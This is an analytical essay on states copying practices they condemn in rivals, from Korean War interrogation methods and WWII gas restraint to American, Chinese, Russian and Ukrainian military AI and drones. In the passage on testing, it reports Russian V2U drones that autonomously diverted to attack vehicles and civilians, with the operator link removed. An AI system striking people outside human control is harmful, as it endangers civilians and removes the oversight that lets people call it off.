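During the Korean War of 1950–53, Chinese and North Korean interrogators obtained false confessions from captured American airmen, including some who said they had dropped germ weapons. The American government denounced the methods, and its delegate Charles Mayo described them to a United Nations committee in October 1953. Albert Biderman, a social scientist who studied the returned prisoners for the US Air Force, published an analysis in 1957 with a chart listing the techniques, which included isolation, exhaustion, threats, humiliation and the enforcement of trivial demands.

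The American armed forces used this knowledge defensively, in courses where soldiers experienced mild versions of the methods and learned to resist them. After 11 September 2001, some officials turned to the same courses for ideas about questioning prisoners. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported in 2008 that Defense Department lawyers had approached the agency that ran the training in December 2001, and that its instructors later taught the techniques to American interrogators. The committee noted that the training was based partly on methods the Chinese had used to extract false confessions.

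The evidence of copying is unusually clear. In July 2008 the *New York Times* reported that a chart used in a class at the Guantánamo Bay prison in December 2002 had come word for word from Biderman's article, a match that similar circumstances could not have produced. But the methods came from China, an old enemy that had no part in the conflict with al-Qaeda. The United States adopted them out of fear of al-Qaeda, and found them in the records of an earlier condemnation.

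American officials then renamed the techniques "enhanced interrogation", and a Justice Department memorandum of August 2002 defined torture so narrowly that the definition excluded most of them. In June 2003 President George W. Bush said that the United States was committed to eliminating torture worldwide and was "leading this fight by example". During these years the State Department's annual human rights reports kept listing sleep deprivation and forced standing among other governments' abuses.

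A state that studies a rival's practice closely enough to defend against it has usually learned how to carry it out. Training to resist interrogation, for example, kept knowledge of the condemned methods available for half a century after the condemnation. Studying a rival can also spread safeguards, as it did with some nuclear safety measures in the Cold War. States can also openly copy captured equipment, as the American military did when it based a drone on an Iranian one.

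### Why gas stayed off European battlefields

In the Second World War, neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe, although the Nazi state murdered prisoners with it in its camps. When war broke out, Britain, France and Germany promised to respect the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession. Several governments had reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so the protocol amounted to a promise not to use chemical weapons first. Schmidt reports that none of the three countries trusted the others to keep that promise for long.

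The Allies repeatedly condemned gas and threatened to retaliate if it was used. In June 1942 Roosevelt's *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas* (1942) called Japan's use of gas in China inhuman and promised "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if it continued. A White House statement of 8 June 1943 extended the warning to all the Axis powers and included Roosevelt's promise that the United States would not use such weapons first. Berlin radio answered that the British and Americans were "creating an alibi" for using banned weapons, according to the Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943). The charge fairly described what had happened in 1915, but it turned out to be wrong this time.

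Schmidt's evidence counts against the idea that moral restraint kept the Allies from using gas. British planners intended to use mustard gas on their own beaches if the Germans invaded, and he concludes that the Allies would have used gas if the military situation had required it. In July 1944 Winston Churchill, by then prime minister, asked his military chiefs for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would be worthwhile. They advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate against British cities. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not resist "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". Moral opinion therefore had some influence, though perhaps only because the military chiefs also opposed using gas.

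Fear influenced the Germans as well. They had developed nerve agents that the Allies did not have, but Otto Ambros, an industrial chemist, later said he had told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had them too.

| Case | Had the enemy already used it? | Could the enemy reply in kind? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British use of gas, 1915 | Yes | It was already doing so | Adopted |
| American submarine warfare against Japan, 1941 | Japan had attacked without warning, by other means | Only to a limited extent | Adopted |
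| American interrogation, 2002 | Not in this conflict | Hardly, as it held few American prisoners | Adopted |
| Gas on European battlefields, 1939–45 | No | Yes, including against cities | Not adopted |

Governments condemned the practice in all four cases, so condemnation can't explain why only one ended in restraint. The prospect of retaliation in kind is a better explanation. It is also consistent with Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Japan's in China from 1937, since neither victim could do much in return. But four cases are a small sample, and they were chosen because they are well known. Gas was also awkward to use, because respirators blunted it and it slowed the attacker's own troops, so governments would find it easier to give up than a weapon that promised a quick victory.

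### The rival as an argument at home

People also cite a rival when nobody is proposing to copy it. A company or ministry that has long wanted something may get a better hearing after a rival succeeds, especially when officials have already called the rival dangerous.

In March 2025, for example, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, sent the White House proposals for the strategy that became *America's AI Action Plan*. It wanted the government to protect developers' ability to train models on copyrighted work without permission. It argued that if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". The company had made the same request before it cited China. The *New York Times* sued it over its training data in December 2023, and around that time OpenAI told a British parliamentary committee that nobody could train leading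 models without copyrighted material. The plan left copyright out, but on the day it was released in July 2025, President Trump said American companies could not be expected to pay for every article, because China was not doing so.

China's cabinet, the State Council, opened its national AI plan of July 2017 by saying that the major developed countries had made AI a strategy for competitiveness and national security, and that China still trailed them. Both points supported a large programme of state investment. But the State Council had already listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, and several ministries had issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016, five months before the American research plan appeared. Foreign progress may well have increased the funding and ambition of China's AI policy, but it can't have started a policy that was already under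 way. The 2017 plan also refers to developed countries in general, without singling out the United States.

Advocates can cite the same rival to support very different policies. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, criticises China's "techno-authoritarian" systems and proposes an international fund for democratic technology, sized at 15 percent of China's estimated spending on such systems. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) uses Chinese diplomacy at the United Nations to argue that Washington should help write international AI rules. Advocates have thus used China to justify looser copyright limits, public spending and more international rule-making. Because the same argument fits so many policies, it explains little about why a government chose any one of them, and researchers should look for what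 a policy's supporters wanted before the rival came up.

### Does the condemnation matter at all?

When a rival does something alarming and effective, politicians denounce it and soldiers ask for the same thing, but a sceptic could say that neither reaction causes the other. The dates in 1915 support this view. Sir John French asked for gas within a day of the attack, before Kitchener had spoken in Parliament and before the newspapers had printed their most graphic accounts. In 1941 the navy was planning its campaign against Japan while the president was denouncing German submarines, and there is no sign that one led to the other. Adoption can also happen without condemnation, since the South American armies that copied Prussia had never denounced it.

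The sceptic is probably right about why armies want a rival's weapon. Condemnation seems to matter more for what a government can say in public and how it must describe its own actions. Schmidt argues that by portraying the Germans as barbaric, Allied officials justified Britain's retaliation to its own people, and the Cabinet did need several meetings before approving the use of gas. The language of reprisal also slightly limited later governments. Once the British and Americans had said that the wrong lay in using gas first, doing so became harder for them to justify, although the evidence from 1944 suggests that fear of retaliation restrained them more.

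The charge of hypocrisy could also restrain a state that adopts a practice it condemns. Farrell and Finnemore thought exposure might eventually force the United States to practise what it preached. There is some evidence for this. In January 2014, after the Snowden leaks, President Obama said that American agencies would stop monitoring the leaders of close allies unless there was a compelling national security reason. The change went further on interrogation. After photographs of abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq appeared in 2004, Congress limited military interrogators to the methods in the army's published manual in 2005. Obama extended the limit to the CIA in 2009, and Congress wrote that into law in 2015.

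It is hard to say how much the charge of hypocrisy contributed to this, because court rulings, a change of president and doubts about the value of the information all pushed the same way. Senator John McCain, who led the effort in Congress, had been tortured as a prisoner in Vietnam, and America's reputation was part of his argument. By contrast, the navy kept to its submarine campaign until the end of the war against Japan. Critics could have made the same accusation, but the policy was winning the war.

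An accusation of hypocrisy also works only if the accused still claims to hold the standard. In a later essay, *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs*, Farrell and Finnemore describe hypocrisy as a middle course between abandoning all ideals and living up to them completely, and suggest that President Trump was too crude to follow it. Critics can't shame a government by comparing it to its rival if it openly says it will do whatever the rival does. They have to argue that the practice is harmful or useless, which is harder to show than a contradiction between two speeches.

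## Military AI: battle concepts, drones and adoption plans

Armed forces routinely study their enemies, and some publish what they learn. This makes copying easier to trace in military AI than in most other fields, although military newspapers are better evidence of what officers read than of what their armies can do.

### What Chinese officers took from American plans

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has studied how the United States fights since the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in six weeks. According to Kim's *Multi-Domain Operations in System-Centric Warfare*, a chapter from a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, Chinese strategists concluded that the American advantage came more from the networks joining satellites, commanders and weapons than from better aircraft.

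Sugiura's *The Lessons of the Russo-Ukrainian War for the Chinese People's Liberation Army* traces one of the PLA's basic ideas of how to fight, the "system of systems operation", to the development of American command networks. The key Chinese word, *tixi*, translates the American term "system of systems", which means a large network made of smaller ones, such as radars, command posts and missile batteries.

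AI entered this thinking in the mid-2010s. Elsa Kania, an American researcher who surveyed PLA writings in 2017, found that officers had paid close attention to the Pentagon's "third offset", a 2014 plan to keep ahead of China and Russia with robots and autonomous systems. AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, also impressed them. PLA writers began to write about "intelligentized warfare", in which AI is central to command and weapons. In their accounts, people and machines make command decisions together, drones attack in swarms, and each side tries to influence how the other thinks.

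The Chinese government named intelligentized warfare as the coming form of war in its defence white paper of July 2019. But when Sugiura wrote, in the fourth year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, the official doctrine was still "informationized local wars", which dates from around 2014 and covers limited wars in which better information is the key to winning. Xi Jinping has told the PLA to develop mechanisation, information technology and AI together, so AI is being added to the older aims rather than replacing them.

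The Gulf War changed Chinese doctrine, but Sugiura judges that the war in Ukraine mostly convinced the PLA that it had already been right. Zhao Xiaozhuo of the PLA's Academy of Military Science thought the Ukrainian army's methods resembled informationized war. He criticised the army of Russia, China's partner, for keeping traces of mechanised war.

*Chinese Views of All-Domain Operations* (Solen, 2020) follows PLA reactions to one American plan as it developed. In October 2016 the US Army published its first paper on "multi-domain battle", which the Pentagon later expanded into joint all-domain operations. The plan is to combine domains (spheres of fighting such as land, air or cyberspace) so that strength in one makes up for weakness in another and opens a short "window of superiority".

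Solen reviewed what two PLA newspapers published about the American idea between 2017 and 2020, along with an episode of a PLA television programme. The Chinese writers described the idea accurately and none of them disputed its logic, but they doubted that the Americans could carry it out, mainly because the army, navy and air force compete for money. In May 2020, Li Mengyuan and Zheng Dazhuang, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science, added that a battle would produce more data than the network could carry, and that some of it would be false. They ended by saying the plan reflected a Cold War mentality and asking whether it would lead to nuclear war. Solen suggests that the PLA did not dispute the logic because it wanted the same ability.

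It is harder to say whether the PLA copied the idea, because the Chinese term is older. On the last day of 2015, ten months before the American paper, Xi ordered the army to move from regional defence to "all-domain operations". But the Chinese word for "domain" can also mean a geographic area, and Xi probably meant an army that could fight far from home. In October 2016 the PLA held a seminar on the subject for more than 400 participants, which covered foreign military theory among other things. Solen doubts that the American paper, published the same month, prompted it.

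After that the Chinese meaning moved towards the American one. Wu Zhonghe and Zhu Xiaoning analysed the American plan in November 2017. Five months later they published an article on China's own all-domain operations, in which forces would act together to create and exploit fleeting opportunities, which reminded Solen of the American windows. This is fairly good evidence of borrowing, because the same two people studied the American plan before writing about the Chinese concept, though their article may represent only their own views.

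The Chinese articles did not include "mission command", the part of the American plan in which a senior officer sets the aim and juniors decide how to reach it. American doctrine relies on mission command because it assumes communications will fail, while the Chinese writers hoped to solve that problem with better networks and AI. Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity would predict the omission, since trusting junior officers takes more reorganisation than buying software. A PLA brigade had reportedly begun to practise mission command by April 2020, so the omission may not last.

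Admirers of Chinese theory in the PLA thought the US was borrowing from China. In November 2017 an associate professor at a PLA university said that the US Army's concept of multi-domain battle added nothing to *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two Chinese officers.

### Two command networks that answer each other

The Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, is the network that all-domain operations need. It is now called CJADC2, with the added C standing for "combined", because allies are meant to join. Kim describes its three steps as sense, make sense and act. Suppose a navy drone photographs a vehicle that might be a missile launcher. Software compares the picture with satellite images and radio signals, and AI estimates what the vehicle is and where it is going. A commander then picks whichever unit can hit it soonest, perhaps an army battery that has never worked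 with the navy. Much of the equipment currently can't exchange data because each service bought its own.

China's counterpart is Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which C4ISRNET, an American defence news site, described in late 2022, based on the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. It also links sensors, commanders and weapons, and uses big data and AI to sort the information they collect. The software looks for weak points in the enemy's network, such as a satellite link or a command post, which Chinese forces then attack with missiles, jamming or hacking. The aim is to collapse the network so that the ships and aircraft depending on it can no longer work together.

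American officials told C4ISRNET that a need to counter JADC2 was driving the Chinese concept. Kim (2026) says instead that China's approach compelled the Pentagon to build JADC2. Both claims can be partly true. The Pentagon started JADC2 around 2019 and the Chinese concept appeared in 2021, so the Chinese could have been responding to it, and Solen's newspaper sources show that PLA researchers were watching the American programme. But Sugiura finds the idea of paralysing an enemy by striking the critical points of its system in a 2015 PLA textbook, a year before the US Army's first paper on multi-domain battle. China would therefore probably have planned something similar without JADC2, though the American programme may account for the timing and some of the language. The officials also had a reason to stress the link, because Congress was questioning the cost of JADC2.

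The older Chinese idea was itself a reaction to the United States. PLA strategists who had watched the United States win with networked forces in the 1991 Gulf War concluded that China should build a similar network and learn to break the American one. The first aim is emulation, and the second is the kind of response Horowitz expected from states that can't match a rival. Kim stresses the second, describing a military designed to undermine the American force, not to mirror it. In response, the Pentagon now wants "kill webs", networks that reroute data when the enemy destroys one link, to replace chains that fail when any link does.

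The American and Chinese networks still look increasingly alike, because a force needs its own sensors, shared data and fast analysis to find the weak point in an enemy's network. Nearly all the features they share are ones the work required. Each side also takes on the weakness it hopes to exploit in the other. Kim points out that connecting American equipment more closely gives an enemy more to aim at, and the same must be true of China's.

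Both are also closer to plans than to working systems. The American services have struggled to coordinate, as PLA writers predicted, and lawmakers have complained about it. The US Navy requested $195 million for its share in the 2023 budget, up from $73 million a year earlier. China put its space, cyber and electronic warfare units under one command in 2015, then dissolved that command in 2024 and set up a new force for information networks.

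### LUCAS, the American Shahed

Iran's Shahed-136 is a propeller-driven drone that flies to a target and explodes on it. It is slow and simple, and its advantage is its low price. Russia has fired thousands of its own version, the Geran, at Ukraine, and one Russian factory can make as many as 5,500 a month, according to FlightGlobal. At that rate, the factory would make 66,000 drones a year. American manufacturers deliver about 600 PAC-3 interceptors a year for the Patriot air defence system, at $4 million to $7 million each, or one for every 110 drones.

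The American military has also acquired such a drone, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), made by SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona. *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat* (2026), from the defence site TWZ, cites an official who told the site in December 2025 that the military "got hold of" a Shahed, examined it and reverse-engineered it, and that LUCAS "pretty much follows the Shahed design". Ukrainian forces reportedly recovered that Shahed.

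SpektreWorks sells a nearly identical version of its attack drone as a practice target for air defence crews, and in August 2025 the US Air Force advertised for a drone that was "representative of the Shahed-136". It isn't clear whether the target or the weapon came first. Either way, a practice target that copies the Shahed is already close to being the same kind of weapon, much as courses on resisting Chinese interrogation kept the methods available to American interrogators.

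LUCAS is smaller than the original. The Pentagon lists its range as about 800 kilometres, against roughly 2,000 for the Shahed. The practice target can carry 18 kilograms, and the Shahed's warhead weighs 40. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, put the price at about $35,000 in December 2025. A Pentagon fact sheet of March 2026 listed prices from $10,000 to $55,000, presumably depending on the equipment inside.

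That December, Central Command set up a unit called Task Force Scorpion Strike to operate the drones, and a ship in the Persian Gulf test-launched one. The unit first fired them in combat on 28 February 2026, the opening day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran. Central Command announced that the drones, "modeled after Iran's Shahed drones, are now delivering American-made retribution" (Ma, 2026, *U.S. military gives Iran a taste of its own medicine*). Iran fired its own Shaheds that day, and at least one hit the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain.

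This time the United States boasted of copying its rival's weapon, Iran's Shahed drone. Washington had condemned Iran for years for supplying Shaheds to Russia, which used them against Ukrainian cities and power stations, but it objected mostly to the buyer and the targets. No treaty forbids cheap drones as the Geneva Protocol forbade gas, so the Americans had nothing to justify. The word "retribution" still fits the old pattern of calling a copied weapon a reprisal, even though the drone unit had been ready for nearly three months.

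LUCAS passes the tests for copying more easily than any other case in military AI. Iran built its drone first, the Americans had a Shahed to work from, and an official confirmed that they followed its design. They would probably have bought cheap attack drones anyway. In August 2023 the Pentagon had announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems quickly, with China's larger forces in mind. Iran's example determined LUCAS's shape and perhaps how soon it arrived. TWZ traces the Shahed itself to an Israeli concept with German roots, and Russia now fits some Gerans with Chinese copies of a German engine, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*.

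None of this copying involved much AI. Central Command said the drones could operate autonomously, but so can the basic Shahed, which flies itself to coordinates entered before launch. Some LUCAS drones carry satellite terminals so that an operator can redirect them, and the design allows for swarming. *U.S. Military's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the drones flew against Iran without AI pilots.

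In May 2026 the Pentagon chose the American company Shield AI to add its Hivemind software to LUCAS drones, which have an Iranian-designed airframe. The software would let one operator direct a group of drones that fly around air defences and divide targets among themselves. Shield AI had been sending hundreds of such AI pilots to Ukraine for use against Russia, at about $1,000 apiece for drones costing $8,000. Its president, Brandon Tseng, said that ten in ten of those drones now hit their targets, compared with one in ten before. He planned LUCAS flight tests for July and a demonstration in the autumn.

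By October 2026 the US Army was also planning to launch LUCAS drones at enemy warships and ballistic missiles (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries*). In November the robotics company Machina won $9 million to show that robots in shipping containers could build the drones near the front (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*).

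### Russia and Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have copied each other in both directions, usually within a year or so.

| Practice | First | Other side follows |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drones that lock on to a target by camera | Russia, mid to late 2023 | Ukraine, demonstrated March 2024 |
| A separate drone branch of the armed forces | Ukraine, mid-2024 | Russia, November 2025 |
| Drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, at scale | Russia, August 2024 | Ukraine, early 2025 |

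Russia's drone branch looks like emulation. Ukraine set up its Unmanned Systems Forces first, and Russia later created a branch with the same name in English. Vladimir Putin announced it in June 2025, after an elite drone unit called Rubicon had proved its worth, according to KEYT. Robert Brovdi, who commands the Ukrainian force, said in May 2026 that the Russians were "copying the existing franchise", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026). By his count, Russian drone personnel grew from 86,000 at the start of the year to 114,000 on 1 May.

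Brovdi has an obvious interest in being seen as the original, and other sources are more cautious. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* concludes that the new branch almost certainly came from lessons of the war. Those lessons could include Russia's own experience. Rubicon also has its own way of improving its drones. It gets equipment directly from manufacturers and reports back to them, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026).

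Rival states can also use the same name for different practices. Ukraine has a programme called the Drone Line, whose units were meant to push the zone where drones can kill from 10 to 15 kilometres beyond the Russian front. One Russian army then had its own Drone Line, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) shows that it was a way of pooling attack drones across 32 kilometres of front to support an offensive. The Russian method didn't require that name, so the Russians probably borrowed it from Ukraine.

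AI guidance is a better example of two armies solving the same problem. Most small drones need a radio link to a pilot, and both armies jam the radio. With machine vision, the pilot picks a target on the screen, the software locks onto it, and the drone steers itself for the last stretch even if the signal is lost. Russia's Lancet attack drone had this first. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, announced that Ukraine would soon have an "analogue", according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Such a public reference to an enemy's model is rare evidence of copying. But both armies had been working on machine vision since at least mid-2023, and jamming alone gave them sufficient reason to do so.

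Neither army got automated targeting to work well at first. In January 2024 a video showed a Russian Lancet drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve and hit a pile of debris. Russian engineers meanwhile went back to wired control, building drones that unspool a thin glass fibre behind them and can't be jammed. Russia used these drones in the Kursk region to cut the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops. Ukrainian units then rushed to get the same technology and bought the spools from Chinese websites, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025).

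Vision guidance has since become common on the Russian side. Every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a plywood and foam drone that volunteers first built in garages, now has it, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The first model cost about $300, compared with some $50,000 for a Lancet. In July 2026 Russia was fitting similar guidance, using software from its own larger drones, to the Gerbera, a $10,000 drone designed as a decoy. It wanted to match the damage Ukraine was doing to its supply lines (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine's AI drones hammer Russian supply lines*, 2026).

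Hardware is easier to copy than software. Russia took apart a captured Hornet, an attack drone from an American-Ukrainian partnership, and reproduced the airframe. But Euromaidan Press reported that the drone's advantage lay in code the Russians did not have. Simple machines are easy to copy. A Ukrainian officer told Dawn that Russia had copied Ukraine's interceptor drone and now printed it from a single block, which was faster and cheaper.

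Both sides also buy from the same suppliers. CSIS examined 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that US-based companies had made more than half of them and Chinese companies less than 9 percent. The V2U, Russia's most autonomous drone, contains an American Nvidia computer and a neural network called YOLOv5, which anyone can download. If Russian and Ukrainian drones recognise a truck in the same way, a shared supplier explains it at least as well as espionage does.

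### Buying AI in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, issued an AI strategy for his department, now called the Department of War. It called for an "AI-first" force and described military AI as a race that speed would win. Its seven priority projects included AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles, and units that would experiment with new ways of using drones. Hegseth also wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

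President Trump followed in June with a memorandum on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, agencies must adapt the best commercial and open-source technology, quickly bring in advanced models from several companies, and build secure computing centres to run them. Companies must get approval before they disable or change a system that troops depend on, an issue in the Pentagon's past disputes with AI suppliers. The memorandum replaced one of President Biden's, which the White House said had burdened adoption with ideology and left the military dependent on a single supplier.

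The PLA has been trying to buy much the same things. Researchers at Georgetown University who read thousands of its purchase requests from 2023 and 2024 found units asking for AI to combine sensor data, advise commanders and guide unmanned vehicles. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek models. Because those models are open, a PLA unit can use one without the company's help.

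The purchase requests from 2023 and 2024 came before Hegseth's strategy but after American work on AI for analysing drone video, so the dates allow borrowing in either direction. The shared features are weak evidence of borrowing because both countries have companies that make strong general-purpose models, and both armies have more reports and pictures than their staff can read. Reading documents is also the kind of near-commercial task on which Horowitz expected the earliest convergence. A purchase request doesn't show that the system arrived or that officers trust it.

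The two governments differed more in their public statements. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, criticised the American military's unrestricted use of AI and warned that letting algorithms decide over life and death could bring about the world of the film *The Terminator*. The White House fact sheet doesn't name China and refers to staying ahead of "every adversary". American officials who talk about Chinese military AI usually treat it as something to outpace, whereas Jiang described American military AI as a danger in itself. Part of the reason may be that a government that believes it is behind has more to gain from restraint. As far as outsiders can see, Jiang's ministry does not enforce such restraint in the tenders that mention DeepSeek.

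### Whether testing came with the weapon

A captured drone comes without test records, safety rules or the reasons for its design, so whoever copies it has to supply them. The US Navy did some of this work for LUCAS before the launch at sea, when a team checked that the ship could store, move and handle the drone safely. The American military also requires a person to approve or supervise lethal strikes, and Shield AI says its software leaves that decision to the operator. These safeguards came from American practice rather than from Iran.

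Russia has mostly tested its drones in combat. The state funds drones like the Molniya after they have worked at the front, which shows whether a weapon can hit its target but is a poor test of what else it hits. In May 2025, according to CSIS, seven V2U drones left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. Versions from that summer still had a modem through which an operator could have reached them, but those Ukraine recovered in October and November did not. Removing the modem defeats jamming but leaves no way for anyone to call the drone off.

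In Ukraine's AI drones, software generally handles particular functions such as navigation and target recognition, and people do the rest, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. But Ukraine faces the same jamming, and in May 2025 Fedorov announced a drone that carries two smaller ones up to 300 kilometres and can find and strike targets by itself. Putting Shield AI's pilot software into a Ukrainian attack drone took eight weeks. Engineers can work that fast because they get results from the front within days, and American forces will receive the method along with the software.

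In Washington, the pressure for speed came from senior leaders. In his strategy, Hegseth listed testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding, and told officials to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using models that don't always behave as intended. In his June memorandum, Trump called for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and kept commanders accountable for their use. He also ordered a new directive on autonomous weapons, with key guidance to be reviewed every year.

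## Tying civilian technology companies to the military

The American and Chinese armed forces both now depend on companies that sell mostly to civilians. China's national policy for drawing such companies into military work is called military-civil fusion. American officials have condemned it as forced cooperation and based sanctions on that charge. Meanwhile, the United States has tightened its ties with technology companies, and in 2026 it tried to punish one that would not accept its terms.

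### How military-civil fusion works

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping called for "civil-military integration", under which China's state arms makers would produce civilian goods to help revive the economy. As China grew richer, its leaders began to ask what the civilian economy could do for the army. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a Georgetown University study, traces the newer term, "military-civil fusion", to 2007, when President Hu Jintao introduced it. Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015.

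Xi was trying to fix a weakness in China's arms industry. CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, describes slow state-owned conglomerates that protected their monopolies and had little to do with the country's best technology companies. Party leaders also wanted to modernise the army without overspending. They had studied the fall of the Soviet Union and blamed it partly on military spending, Kania writes in The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*.

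Xi set up a central commission in January 2017 to coordinate the policy, and he heads it. The Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, has its own science and technology commission, which looks for commercial technology worth adopting. Provinces and cities run industrial parks and "demonstration zones", and an AI centre in Tianjin works with the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Since 2015, governments and investors have announced more than 35 funds for companies involved in military-civil fusion, with a combined target of over $68.5 billion. CNAS warns against relying on that total, because some funds spend less than they raise and others may pass the money back to the state arms industry.

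A Chinese start-up that wants to sell image-recognition software to the PLA can look for tenders on the public bidding platforms that the military began to open in 2015. It must meet secrecy rules, and if it works on advanced weapons it also needs a certificate that only about 1,000 private companies held in 2016. It can't get the necessary licences if it has foreign investors, even from Hong Kong. The security company Qihoo 360 gave up its American stock listing and relisted in China, apparently to show its loyalty.

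The start-up then bids against other companies. A first contract may be small, but it can lead to invitation-only work, often at better margins than civilian customers offer. Subsidies and tax breaks also attract companies, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI*. The PLA's requests are very specific. CSET's *China’s Military AI Wish List*, from the same Georgetown centre as the study by McFaul and colleagues, suggests that the PLA writes them this way to reach commercial suppliers outside the old defence industry.

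### How much fusion there is

In 2019 Chinese experts estimated that only 2 percent of the country's private high-tech companies did any defence work, mostly in supporting roles. The figure for 2010 was below 1 percent.

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and studied the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Close to three-quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership. Together these companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. But state-owned companies and research institutes with old ties to the army made up eleven of the top fifteen winners, while the newcomers mostly won a few contracts each.

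The two sets of figures are compatible because one measures the share of companies that supply the army and the other measures the share of the army's AI suppliers that are new. A small fraction of a huge technology sector can make up most of a list of 338 suppliers. The sums are also modest. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000.

The data leave out secret contracts, and some companies that report no state ownership probably have hidden ties to the state. McFaul and colleagues also can't tell whether the fusion policy brought the newcomers in. These companies might have come anyway, because they had the AI that the PLA needed. The PLA published about 20 percent more AI awards between May and December 2024 than in the same months of 2023, so its demand was growing.

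### The American model

China copied the United States first. Chinese defence researchers also use the term military-civil fusion for American practice, and they think the United States has achieved the most of it. The Strategy Bridge article reports that they still cite a 1990s study on integrating civilian and military industry by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research arm of Congress. The study came up unexpectedly in conversation when Kania visited Beijing.

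Some Chinese bodies have obvious American counterparts. Observers have described the PLA's science and technology commission as China's answer to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funded the early internet. The Central Military Commission's equipment department has directed a DARPA-style contest for software that reads text for military intelligence. In Shenzhen, a centre of the electronics industry, the science and technology commission created a "rapid response small group" to find commercial technology for the army. Some Chinese reports called it "China's DIUx", after the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley.

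This is strong evidence of emulation, because the American bodies came first, Chinese experts studied them, and Chinese writers themselves identified them as the model. The resemblance in form is weaker evidence, since any army that wants to buy from technology companies would put an office near them. China would have had some policy of this kind without the American example, because Deng's programme was decades old and the inefficiency of the state arms makers was a domestic problem. The United States probably influenced the design of particular institutions more than the decision to pursue military-civil fusion.

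China did not copy the whole American system. Ties between American industry and the armed forces grew over decades from partnerships that began in the Second World War, whereas Beijing is trying to build such ties quickly through plans and a central commission. CNAS argues that China's version lacks the rule of law, which lets an American company work with the government without fearing that officials will seize its technology.

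### Condemnation and sanctions

The first Trump administration described China's military-civil fusion as compulsory. Vice President Mike Pence said that Chinese companies had to share their technology with the army "by law and presidential fiat". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said much the same in January 2020. CNAS found no such law. The Chinese Communist Party's constitution has mentioned fusion since 2017, but only in a list of strategies for party members to carry out. Legislators put a fusion law on their agenda in 2012 and had a draft by 2018, but it stalled.

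Pence and Pompeo were wrong about the law but had a point about the Chinese state's power over companies. The National Security Law of 2015 gives every company a vague duty to protect national security, and under the National Defence Law anyone who refuses defence obligations can be punished. Officials can also press a company without citing any law. CNAS concluded that incentives mattered more than coercion, because officials can force a company to hand over a particular invention but can't force thousands of suppliers to cooperate well.

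Washington based several sanctions on its charge against China's policy of military-civil fusion. An order of May 2020 denied visas to many Chinese students and researchers with ties to universities involved in fusion. The order defined fusion as acquiring and diverting foreign technology, which CNAS considered a description of technology transfer in general. In November 2020 President Trump barred Americans from investing in listed "Communist Chinese military companies", saying that fusion compelled civilian companies to support the military. Congress then told the Pentagon to keep a list of Chinese military companies that includes contributors to fusion, and in January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent, the owner of WeChat. Fusion also became an argument for the broad export controls whose history Kot traced.

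Defense One (2021) called the underlying concerns legitimate, since Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the army. But it judged some of the claims overblown. The administration had tried to ban TikTok, partly for being an "active" participant in military-civil fusion, but could produce little evidence of harm. *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023), testimony to a congressional commission, still described the policy as an important part of Beijing's attempt to overtake the United States, especially in fields where the American lead is insecure.

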